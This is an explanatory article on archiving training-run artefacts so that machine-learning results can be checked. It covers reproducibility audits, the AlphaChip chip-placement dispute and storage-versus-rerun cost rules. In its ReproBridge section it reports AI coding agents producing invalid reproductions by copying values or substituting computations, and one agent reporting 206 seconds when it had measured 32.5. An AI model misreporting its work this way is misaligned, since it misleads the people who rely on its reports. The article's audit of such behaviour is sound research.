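# Archiving the artefacts of expensive machine-learning training runs so that results can be checked

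## Why expensive training runs are hard to reproduce

A machine-learning model acquires its behaviour from data during a training run, a computation that may occupy one graphics processor (GPU) for an afternoon or a large data centre for months. Researchers then publish claims about the model, such as how accurate it is or what changed when they altered the data. A reader who doubts a claim can in principle repeat the run, but it often costs more than the reader can afford. The check then depends on the files that the original team kept. Archiving a run means deciding which files to keep, and where, so that other people can test the results without paying for the run again.

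### What a run does and what it leaves behind

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program draws a batch of examples from the data, computes the model's predictions and measures their error as a single number, the loss. A routine called the optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, and the program repeats these steps with the next batch. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token.

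Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small language models in this way. Each update used 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each run stopped after at most 30,517 updates, or about half a billion tokens. Parra held back a tenth of the data, measured the loss on it every 1,000 updates and kept the version with the lowest loss. Leading models go through the same cycle with tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

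An artefact here is any file a study uses or produces that helps others check its results. Some artefacts exist before the run starts: the code, the settings, the data, a record of how the researchers prepared the data, and the random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. During the run, a training log records losses, settings, interruptions and interventions. The training code also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at known points in training. A checkpoint may hold only the weights, which are enough to run the model, or the full training state, which adds the optimiser's stored values, the random-number state and the position in the data so that training can resume. Evaluating the model afterwards produces values, such as a prediction for every test question, and the researchers calculate the published figures from these.

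Weights are unusual among these files because nobody can read them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, separate symbolic artefacts, such as training scripts, from trained ones. An engineer can inspect a script and infer what it does, but inspecting a list of weights reveals neither how the model behaves nor where the weights came from. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, shows that the file has not changed, but not whether the procedure in the paper produced it. Evidence of that has to come from the other artefacts. For example, *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not*, a September 2026 paper on language-model design, comes with intermediate checkpoints, so that others can study how the model learned as well as its final state, and with complete logs against which they can verify the reported trends.

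### Four ways of checking a result

Machine learning has terms for repeated experiments, but authors use them inconsistently. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, recommend "reproducibility" for an independent researcher getting reasonably similar results with the original data and set-up, "replicability" for consistent results with new data or a different set-up, and "repeatability" for a team repeating its own work. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, adopt a scale based on what a study's authors share, from R1 (a written description only) to R4 (description, code and data). Neither scheme accounts for cost, so a study can reach R4 and still be too expensive for any of its readers to repeat. For expensive runs, it is more useful to classify checks by how much computing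 they require, which gives four ways of checking.

Re-analysis is the least demanding check because the checker recomputes the published statistics from archived calculated values and runs no model. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose in *Position* that conference reviewers do this routinely. They timed five experienced reviewers and found that a short evaluation script took about 5 minutes and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. Such a check catches mistakes in computing a score or copying it into the paper. It offers little protection against fraud because, as they concede, somebody could forge the result files.

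Re-evaluation means running archived weights again to obtain new measurements. This would expose forged result files, and it lets the checker run tests that the model's makers never ran. One audit examined 263 checkpoints released by other groups to test claims about "unlearning", the removal of chosen training data's influence from a finished model. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) estimates that a full set of measurements on one checkpoint takes under 40 minutes on part of a single GPU. The weakness of re-evaluation is that the weights include no record of their training, and Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that one can hardly tell from parameters alone which data was used. If a team trained its model on the test questions, by accident or otherwise, re-evaluation would still reproduce the score.

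To check a run's history by partial replay, a checker loads an archived full training state, repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result with the record. In tests of the verification framework *SciCheck* (2026) on very small networks of 300,000 weights, re-executing ten segments of a submitted run took less than a second, while retraining took between 6 and 25 seconds. The complete procedure, however, took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining, because it includes a full-length reference run to establish how large a mismatch should arouse suspicion. Such a reference run is out of the question for a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

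Retraining repeats the whole run from the start. It is the only direct test of whether the recipe works and whether the original result depended partly on luck.

| Way of checking | Artefacts it needs | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Calculated values, analysis code | The published statistics follow from the recorded outputs | Whether the model produced those outputs |
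| Re-evaluation | Weights, evaluation code, test data | The model performs as reported, on the original tests and on new ones | How the weights came about |
| Partial replay | Full training state, a later checkpoint or log entry for comparison, training code, the data for that stretch | The stated procedure produced this stretch of the run | The stretches nobody replayed |
| Retraining | Training code, settings, all the training data | The recipe leads to the reported kind of result | Whether the original weights came from that recipe |

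### One study at three levels

Parra's study shows how the costs are spread out in a real case. Parra tested whether models trained on computer code predict human brain activity as well as models trained on English. The study used 25 models, each with its own seed, with five for each of five bodies of text (English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code). Parra measured how well the models' internal activity predicted brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. The English-trained models had higher correlations than the code-trained models on two benchmarks, by 0.053 and 0.059, and there was no reliable difference on two others.

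Anyone can check the arithmetic behind these numbers in minutes on an ordinary processor, because Parra released a bundle of results from which every reported statistic can be calculated. A reader needs the checkpoints, the brain data and a GPU to recompute the bundle itself. Retraining each model takes 10 to 11 hours on one A40, a data-centre GPU, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to convert the text into tokens. Retraining all 25 models would therefore take roughly 290 to 425 hours on that GPU, or 12 to 18 days, and a reader cannot replay only part of the training.

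This study is cheap by current standards and its author was careful, but the archive is still incomplete. Parra published the weights for only one of the five seeds, which covers five of the 25 models. The training logs for those five no longer exist, so the number of updates and the choice of checkpoint are unknown. The other 20 models have logs but no public weights, so no model has both. This gap also affects the main claim, because its statistics depend on variation among the five seeds. Outsiders can't measure that variation from the public weights, which include only one seed per body of text. They would need to use the result bundle, which preserves the variation, or retrain the models.

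Retraining would not recover the missing models. Parra warns that results are "not bit-identical across devices", since different hardware rounds and orders arithmetic differently, and a new seed changes the results much more. The study measures the effect of the seed with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same set of sentences and equals 1 when the arrangements match up to rotation and scale. Between seeds, the English-trained models averaged 0.90 and the assembly-trained ones 0.69. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.67, so assembly models with different seeds resembled each other only slightly more than untrained networks did.

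The broader pattern was more consistent than the individual models, with every English-trained model beating every untrained one on the two benchmarks where English had the advantage. Semmelrock and colleagues have terms for repeats that do not match the original outcome but still support the same analysis or the same interpretation. Retraining is a good test of an interpretation, but checking a claim about one particular model, such as that a released system passed a safety test, requires the original weights.

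### What a repeat costs now

Few of the runs that attract attention are as cheap as Parra's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute (total calculation) used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. A longer Epoch AI series, which starts in 2016 and includes image and game-playing systems, shows costs rising 2.4-fold a year. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already calls independent replication "cost-prohibitive".

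*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The table below compares four GPUs with Epoch AI's estimates for well-known models. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes H100-class GPUs running at 35% of their peak speed, the top of the range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses for this kind of training. The calculation ignores that the larger models would not fit in the memory of four GPUs.

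| Model and year | Training compute (arithmetic operations) | Estimated cost (2023 dollars) | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $4,000 | 16 days |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 7 years |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 480 years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 11,000 years |

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues), which used a dataset of 650 notable models, found that academic laboratories produced around 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry and one from academia. Many company researchers could not afford to repeat a frontier run either. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed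 229 first authors, and found no strong correlation between computing resources and whether researchers worked in academia or industry.

Waiting makes a training run somewhat cheaper to repeat. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, so the price of repeating a given run halves about every 1.7 years. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million training cost would take about nine years to fall to $1 million. Shared public machines also help. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, but a programme with so many users will not spend tens of millions of dollars on checking one result.

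Someone who could afford to repeat a final training run would still repeat only part of the work behind it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over similar periods. The rest went on smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These estimates are rough and cover only three companies. Still, claims that one setting worked better than another usually rest on those earlier experiments, so repeating the final run does not test them.

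Researchers become less likely to repeat a training run as its cost rises. A university group might repeat a $4,000 run to settle an argument. Very few would repeat a $2 million run, and it is hard to imagine anyone spending $40 million to check a paper. At that price and above, the archive is the only evidence about the run. Access to hardware can also be an obstacle. One experiment in a paper on training models across several institutions needs simultaneous time on leading supercomputers at four facilities. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) notes that a reviewer can reproduce the experiment's general trend at small scale, but not the experiment itself. Outsiders also have no recipe to follow for most of the best-known models, whatever their budget. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 80 were released without their training code.

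## What missing artefacts prevent: audits and the AlphaChip dispute

Some published models are inexpensive to run, making a prediction in milliseconds, but outsiders still cannot confirm their scores because a file is missing, unlabelled or broken. Two audits from 2026 measured how often this happens. The long dispute over AlphaChip, a Google method for laying out computer chips, shows how missing files can prolong a disagreement even after both sides have run experiments.

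### Fifty models, nine confirmed scores

*Critical Artifacts Improve Reproducibility of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models on CASF-2016* (Eaves, Needs and Woldring, 2026) audits 50 models that predict how tightly a small molecule, such as a candidate drug, binds to a protein. The models date from 2021 to 2024, and each has a published score on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 protein–molecule pairs with known binding strengths. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured strengths, which equals 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship. Researchers presenting new models often copy older scores into their comparison tables without rerunning the models, so one wrong score can mislead readers of many later papers.

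The auditors looked for five artefacts and called a model runnable if all five were public.

| What the auditors looked for | Models, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Prediction code | 38 |
| Training code | 37 |
| Code for preparing the inputs | 36 |
| Licence (after the auditors had asked for one) | 36 |
| Trained weights | 23 |
| All five | 17 |
| All five, and the published score confirmed | 9 |

Weights were missing most often. A reader would have to retrain the 27 models that lacked them, which Eaves and colleagues consider commonly infeasible because the settings and data splits are undocumented or the computing costs too much. Missing licences were the easiest to fix. At first 21 models had no licence, which left outsiders with no right to use the code. The auditors asked for licences, mostly through public requests on the repositories, and seven models gained one.

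"Runnable" here requires training code and a licence, although a model can make predictions without either. The 17 runnable models are therefore those with complete archives, and a few of the others might well run too.

For the 17, the auditors carried out a re-evaluation. They ran the released weights on the 285 pairs, computed the correlation and resampled the pairs 5,000 times to obtain a 95% interval. A model passed if its published score fell inside. This is a generous test. By a standard approximation, the interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.81 to 0.88, while the published scores of all 50 models only span 0.725 to 0.886. The same weights on the same data should agree far more closely than that, so rounding differences between computers are an unlikely explanation for the eight failures. Five of them had specific causes:

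| Model | Published score | Score obtained | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoFormer | 0.881 | 0.717 | Weights for only 3 of 10 models, no instructions for combining them |
| ConBAP | 0.864 | 0.424 | Preparation code failed on some proteins, and the auditors' workaround probably changed the inputs |
| egGNN | 0.86 | 0.669 | No code for producing one of the input formats |
| HAC-Net | 0.846 | 0.777 | Preparation code relied on an outside software interface that no longer works |
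| ET-Score | 0.827 | 0.385 | Preparation code divided by zero |

The other three, AEScore, IGModel and PIGNet2, each came with more than one weight file and no label showing which had produced the published score. IGModel had two files and PIGNet2 had four. IGModel and PIGNet2 also had faults in their preparation code, but the auditors found no obvious bug in AEScore and suspect that they used the wrong checkpoint. However, they ran every file and kept the best result, so a wrong choice among the files can't fully explain the gap. If none of the released files reaches the published score, the right one may be missing from the archive, or the original team may have combined several, and a one-line description of each file would have made clear which.

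TopoFormer's published score was the second highest among the 50 papers and came from a consensus of ten fine-tuned models, only three of which are public. Averaging those three gave 0.717, lower than any score in the 50 papers. This neither confirms nor refutes the published score, because the seven missing models may be better or the team may have combined the models in some other way. If the team had also released its 285 final predictions, anyone could at least have recomputed the correlation.

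One researcher made all the attempts on a single university cluster, spending two to four hours debugging each model that needed it. The original authors could probably have fixed some of the failures. Some of the eight unconfirmed scores may therefore be correct, but a reader of those papers cannot tell which.

### Repairing an archive after publication

A second audit covers newer papers and a wider range of machine learning. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) started from the 742 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected as Spotlights in 2026. They identified 241 that had released code and were not purely theoretical, and drew 50 of these at random. They then dropped six because code or other artefacts were unavailable, four because the experiments needed too much compute and four because the experiments depended on closed models. The remaining 36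 papers yielded 1,463 tasks, each to reproduce one number from a main results table.

Deciding whether a repeat matches the original requires some idea of how much the number varies anyway. Wang and colleagues describe a measurement as

Y = μ + D + ε

where Y is the score that somebody obtains and μ is the average score that faithful runs of the experiment would give. D is the shift caused by departing from the specified experiment, for instance by using the wrong batch size, and ε is the random variation between runs. Averaging many repeats shrinks ε but leaves D untouched, since every repeat with the wrong batch size has the same shift. The published score is also a single observation with its own ε, so it is not an exact value for others to hit.

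Five people reproduced the tasks independently, on separate servers and from the same version of the code. They could use AI coding agents, but had to inspect the scripts and measurements themselves. From the mean x̄ and standard deviation s of the five scores, Wang and colleagues calculated a compatibility interval for each task:

x̄ ± the larger of 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 0.01 × |x̄|

The number 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution for five observations and 95% coverage, and the 1/5 allows for uncertainty in the mean. The first term is about three standard deviations, and the second sets a minimum of 1% of the mean on either side. If the five scores average 80.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a published score between about 78.5 and 81.5 is compatible. A score above the interval counts as a mismatch even when higher scores are better.

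| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, with little variation between the five runs | 701 | 47.9% |
| Matched, with more variation | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but the published number was incompatible | 183 | 12.5% |
| Did not run because of missing artefacts, software dependencies or defects in the code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much compute or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

About 70% of the tasks matched, but this rate is not comparable with the 9 models out of 50, because Wang and colleagues had already excluded papers without code and put far more work into each paper. Some of the matches are also weak evidence. In the second row, the five runs differed by more than 10% of the published score, and a spread that wide produces an interval that makes a match likely.

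The main experiment tested whether a repaired archive helps the next AI agent that uses it. An AI model used each paper and its code to produce a "refined" artefact containing corrected code, software setup instructions, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide explaining the choices. Four models then attempted the 1,029 tasks that people had reproduced, starting from either the original code or the refined artefact. Average success was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the refined artefact. The gain was 5.5 percentage points for the strongest model and 23.2 for the weakest. These percentages leave out the 434 tasks that people had failed to reproduce, so they overstate how often an agent would succeed on a paper picked at random.

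Many of the repairs were tiny. In one paper's released code, the data loader silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent using that code measured a loss of 8.898. With the refined artefact, the loss fell to 2.288, close to the published 2.303. Another paper left out how to combine several distances into one score. An agent added four of them and reported 60, but the published score of 15 was their average. In both cases the error is all D, and repeating the runs would not have exposed it.

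Wang and colleagues also tested how much the explanations matter, using one model and 287 of the tasks. Success was 73.9% with the original code and 93.0% with the full refined artefact. It was 81.2% with the working directory from an earlier attempt, which contained code, scripts and logs but no guide, so the working directory gave less than half of the refined artefact's benefit. Removing only the guide from the refined artefact lowered success by 3.8 points, and removing the corrected code lowered it by 5.2.

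Some matching numbers were not real reproductions. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 869 numerical matches when working from the original code, but a separate AI auditor rejected 173 of them for faults such as copying a value or substituting a different computation. In one timing experiment, the execution records showed that an agent had measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection to the full dataset. Two people who checked a sample of 818 outcomes found 39 invalid ones, eight of which the auditor had missed.

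The audit covers little of the most expensive work. Wang and colleagues excluded papers that needed too much compute before they started, and set aside another 65 tasks partly for the same reason. Their method also depends on runs being cheap to repeat, because it takes five to estimate ε and more to check whether a repair has removed D. The repairs cost about $140 per paper in AI fees, plus GPU time, which is inexpensive when the experiment fits on one server. Nobody can repair the archive of a multimillion-dollar run this way, so the team has to record the settings, fixes and aggregation rules during the run.

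### AlphaChip and the first outside check

The missing artefacts in the AlphaChip case were data and weights, and the training run was fairly cheap. A chip contains macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and a far larger number of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that the wires stay short and signals arrive on time. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature* in June 2021, presented a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward.

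The model places macros one at a time on a grid. A second program then places clusters of standard cells around them, and the system scores the layout with a "proxy cost", a quick substitute for the slow measurement of a finished chip design:

proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

A lower cost gives a higher reward. The team reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. The team also reported better results than those from RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it can go on to find a better one.

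Google pre-trained the model on 20 blocks of its own AI processor, the TPU, before using it on a new chip. The two sides later disagreed about this pre-training. The main results came from five other TPU blocks. All of these designs are trade secrets, and the paper offered the code "upon reasonable request".

Google published code under the name Circuit Training in January 2022, seven months after the paper. Two functions, the proxy cost and the placement of standard cells, came only as compiled programs that outsiders could run but not read. The release did not include pre-trained weights, TPU blocks or the code for the simulated-annealing comparison. The paper set both γ and λ to 0.01, but the code set γ to 1.0 and λ to 0.5, and Google engineers advised outsiders to use 0.5 for both.

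Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written a welcoming commentary on it. In March 2023, his group published the first outside check, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The group reconstructed the two hidden functions, wrote its own simulated annealing code and trained Google's model from scratch on three public chip designs, each in two manufacturing technologies.

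Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five. Google's method had less total timing delay than annealing in four. Human experts beat Google's method on the larger designs. The group also shared one prepared design with Google engineers, who trained on it in-house and obtained similar learning curves. This supports the group's set-up for training from scratch, but doesn't show what pre-training would have added.

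According to Communications of the ACM (2023), a computing magazine, the UCSD group considered the pre-training impossible to repeat because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the code for it. The group could also point to a statement in Google's own repository that training from scratch on Ariane, a public processor design, gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper.

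### Google's reply and *Nature*'s investigation

Goldie and Mirhoseini objected immediately that a learning method will do worse if it has never seen a chip. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) later set out their full case and compared the UCSD test to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. In their own experiments on Ariane, a model without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in 6. They also reject the claim that the code did not allow pre-training, arguing that pre-training only means running the method on several examples.

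Their second complaint was about compute. The UCSD group had used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with the *Nature* team's 512, and 8 GPUs, compared with 16. Goldie and colleagues also argue that the UCSD runs stopped too early, which they could do because the group had published training logs for four of its six test cases. In two of the logs the loss was still falling when training ended, and in the other two it had jumped partway through and not settled. Finally, they object that the test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, whereas Google's method was built for chips below 7 nanometres, where wiring problems differ.

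They also complained that they could not repeat the UCSD results without the synthesised netlists, the files that list each chip's components and connections. They say they had asked for the 45-nanometre netlists more than ten times since February 2024 without receiving them, while the 12-nanometre ones were proprietary. So for a time, neither side could rerun the other's main experiment.

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. Kahng retracted the commentary. Goldie and colleagues report that the investigation, which included a second round of peer review, ended in their favour in April 2024, and they quote an editor's message that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's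 authors. Google DeepMind announced the addendum and a pre-trained checkpoint in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, which also gave the method the name AlphaChip.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) still objects that the addendum's new results concern one more proprietary block. Markov also points out that the checkpoint came without information about its training data, so nobody can rule out that the data included a test circuit. Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov offers no evidence of such contamination. They add that Markov co-wrote an unpublished internal Google critique of the method and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues also have a stake in the dispute, because they created the method.

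Markov also cites court filings in which a dismissed Google researcher alleges fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher admitted having no evidence for the suspicion. *Nature*'s decision is hard for outsiders to assess because the journal treats such cases as confidential, so readers learned the outcome but not what evidence the editors had seen.

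### What the released checkpoint changed

With the checkpoint, outsiders could test the pre-training objection directly. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, went through Google's complaints one by one. They fine-tuned the released checkpoint on each test chip, raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256 and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest. They also added a 7-nanometre technology. They kept to 8 GPUs, citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers recommending this set-up.

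Across three designs, each in three technologies, annealing produced a lower proxy cost than the fine-tuned checkpoint in six of nine cases and shorter wires in seven. The checkpoint again had better total timing in six. Human experts did better than the checkpoint in five of the six cases with larger designs. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

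These results make it unlikely that the lack of pre-training explains the 2023 findings. On Ariane, the pre-trained model took about as long to reach a good layout as one trained from scratch, whereas Google reported 6 hours with pre-training and 48 without. One result does support Google, because on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed altogether while the pre-trained model learned to produce good layouts. Annealing still did slightly better there, with a proxy cost of 0.693 against 0.707, in about a twentieth of the time.

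The UCSD group also pre-trained its own model on altered copies of the public designs. On Ariane, this model did worse than Google's checkpoint in all three technologies. That fits Google's claim that varied pre-training data matter, and it means the public designs were no substitute for the 20 secret blocks. Without access to the checkpoint, the group could have run many more experiments and Google could still have objected, correctly, that they tested an inferior model.

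Missing data can make even an inexpensive run impossible to repeat. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, fine-tuning the checkpoint on one of the larger designs for 64 hours costs about $2,100, and annealing the same design costs about $36. A well-funded university group can afford both, but it could not repeat the original pre-training at any price, because the data were secret.

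### Which artefacts could settle which disagreement

Several of the disagreements were about facts that a particular file could establish, and the two sides made progress when someone released that file.

| Disagreement | Artefact that bears on it | Public? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the 2023 check fail because it lacked pre-training? | Pre-trained weights | Since 2024 | Probably not: annealing still led on proxy cost in six of nine cases |
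| Did the 2023 training runs stop too early? | Training logs | For four of six test cases | The logs support Google, but longer runs led to the same conclusions |
| Does the method depend on a starting layout from commercial software? | Code | Mostly | Little effect in the newer version |
| Did the practice data include test circuits? | A record of the pre-training data | No | Open |
| Was the annealing in the 2021 paper a fair opponent? | Its code, settings and layouts | No | Open |
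| Were the 2021 results on TPU blocks correct? | The block designs, or at least the layouts and measurements | No | Open |

The third row is a rare case where the two sides converged. In 2023 the UCSD group found that replacing the starting layout with a meaningless one made wires up to 10% longer. Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived and reported that removing the starting layout made no difference on a TPU block. When the UCSD group repeated the test with Google's updated code, a different technology and longer training, the starting layout hardly mattered. Because three things changed at once, the repeat does not explain the earlier result, but neither side now has a reason to argue about the starting layout's effect in the current version.

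The checkpoint could not settle the last three rows. Weights contain no readable list of the circuits they were trained on. Google DeepMind also did not state in its announcement whether these weights produced the 2021 results. If they did not, even a perfect re-evaluation could not confirm or refute the figures in the paper.

Google withheld the TPU designs for secrecy, but a company can document a result without revealing the whole design. Markov notes that Google did not release even sanitised versions of the blocks. A table with the proxy cost and final measurements of every run would have allowed a re-analysis, and fingerprints of the practice circuits would have let an outsider with a test circuit check whether it exactly matched one of them. These records would not have proved that the measurements were honest, but they would have left less to dispute.

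Google could also have avoided the secrecy problem by running its best pre-trained model on public designs and publishing the layouts. A macro layout is little more than a list of coordinates, and anyone with standard chip-design software can measure its quality. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, several academics ask for such results, and the magazine reports that it asked Google for benchmark figures but did not get them. Google's researchers reply that they published results on Ariane and, in a follow-up paper, on a public contest benchmark from 2015. Markov notes that designs in that benchmark have only a handful of macros each, compared with hundreds in the critics' test sets.

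The UCSD group lost artefacts too. The program it used in 2023 to group standard cells gives a different result each time and accepts no random seed, so the group cannot regenerate the prepared designs from its first paper. Saving those designs would have avoided the problem. For the updated study, the group wrote a version that accepts a seed. It also published the software environment for its annealing runs, which now give identical results on different processors. Outside researchers have since replicated the annealing results. Google's model remains less predictable. When it is trained twice with the same seed on the same machine, one run can learn normally and the other fail. Anyone who reruns it needs the original team's logs to know whether a failed run is unusual. Google had posted a training log for Ariane, but it is no longer online.

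Other parts of the dispute are matters of judgement that no archive could resolve. Google's researchers think it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released after their 2020 preprint, while the UCSD group replies that earlier versions existed and perform similarly. The two sides also disagree about how far a test on 45-nanometre designs applies to modern chips. Google's strongest evidence is that it used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. This deserves some weight, because a company has good reason not to put inferior layouts into its most important chips, but outsiders cannot learn from it how well annealing or a commercial program would have done on the same blocks. Google did run a blind comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, in which its method beat two commercial programs by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied, but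 licence terms prevent it from publishing the details. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the 2021 claims by anyone outside Google.

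## Comparing the cost of storage with the cost of running again

Google and the UCSD group would have had less to argue about if both had kept and published every file. Few teams can do that for a large run, where a single checkpoint may take up several terabytes, so most have to weigh the cost of storing a file against the cost of producing it again. Researchers who simulate weather, climate and engineering problems have faced this choice for longer than machine-learning researchers have, and much of the published reasoning comes from them.

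### The decision rule

*Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Computational Research* (Sandve, Nekrutenko and colleagues, 2013) gave an early, informal version of the rule, advising researchers to archive every intermediate result unless the storage needed was "prohibitive". *A Cost-Effective Strategy for Storing Scientific Datasets with Multiple Service Providers* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2016) showed how to calculate whether to store a result or generate it again. Its motivating example was a group at Swinburne University in Australia that simulates the crushing of aluminium honeycombs. One simulation takes from several hours to about a hundred hours and can produce hundreds of gigabytes. The group had room only for recent results, so it had to rerun a simulation whenever somebody wanted older results.

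In Yuan and colleagues' model, a deleted file costs its regeneration price every time someone needs it. A stored file costs a steady rent, plus a transfer charge each time. Adding the labour of curation, which means labelling, documenting and checking the files, gives a rule for archives. Keep an artefact if

C + S × T < n × (R − A)

where C is the one-off cost of curation, S is the cost of storage per year, T is the number of years, n is the expected number of uses in that time, R is the cost of regenerating the artefact once, and A is the cost of fetching the stored copy.

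S is the easiest term to estimate, because it is the file size multiplied by the provider's price. The team chooses T, and ten years is a reasonable default because questions can arise long after publication. In the AlphaChip dispute, researchers were still running new experiments after four years. The team can estimate C by multiplying the expected hours of work by hourly pay. C can be the largest item. *Open Science Expectations for Simulation-Based Research* (Mullendore, Mayernik and Schuster, 2021) reports that some researchers spend over half of their funded time on data curation.

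The cost of running again, R, includes computing, labour and the wait for the result, and it depends on which other files have survived. If a team loses its table of test predictions but still has the weights, it can recreate the table with a short evaluation. If it has lost the weights too, it has to train the model again. Yuan and colleagues account for this by mapping which files each file comes from and calculating the cost of regenerating it from the nearest ones still in storage. Every such chain starts with the code, settings and data records. These are usually small, apart from the data itself, and without them nobody can regenerate anything else.

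The hardest term to estimate is n, because nobody knows in advance whether a result will be disputed. It is easier to calculate the break-even value, (C + S × T) / (R − A), and then ask whether n is likely to be higher. A break-even value of 0.05 means that keeping the file saves money on average if there is more than a 5% chance that someone will need it once. That person may well be outside the original team. The team pays for storage, but its readers would pay for a rerun, so a team that counts only its own uses will delete too much.

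### Files that a rerun cannot recreate

The rule assumes that a rerun produces the same file. Yuan and colleagues therefore apply their model only to generated data and leave out original data, such as instrument readings, which nobody can produce twice. Weights are also generated data, but as Parra's models showed, a rerun on other hardware or with a new seed gives different ones. For a question about one specific model, R is effectively infinite, so the team should keep the original weights if it can afford to.

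A rerun can't replace the original training log either, because it produces a new log with its own interruptions, which doesn't show when the loss jumped in the first run. If R includes only the price of computing, the rule undervalues any file that a rerun can't replace.

Simulation researchers have built systems that rely on exact reruns. Di Girolamo, Schmid and colleagues (2019) describe *SimFS*, a file system that keeps a simulation's restart files, the equivalent of full training states, and discards most of its output. When an analyst opens a missing file, the system recreates it by running the simulation forward from the closest earlier restart file. It deletes other output when the disk fills up. For a climate simulation used 100 times over five years, the researchers estimate that this approach would cost under $100,000, compared with more than $200,000 for storing everything.

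That saving depends on the simulation giving bitwise-identical output when it restarts. Where this isn't guaranteed, the system can compare the new file's checksum, which is similar to a hash, with the original's. Machine-learning teams can do the same at almost no cost by recording the hash of every checkpoint before deleting it. Anyone who regenerates a checkpoint can then compare hashes to tell whether it is identical to the deleted one or only a substitute.

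### How large a checkpoint is

The size of a checkpoint depends on how many bytes the training program stores for each parameter, or weight. For large models, the program usually does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. These are too coarse to record the tiny change that each update makes, so the program also keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, stores two more numbers per weight. Both are running averages based on the gradient, the slope that shows which way to shift the weight.

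| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

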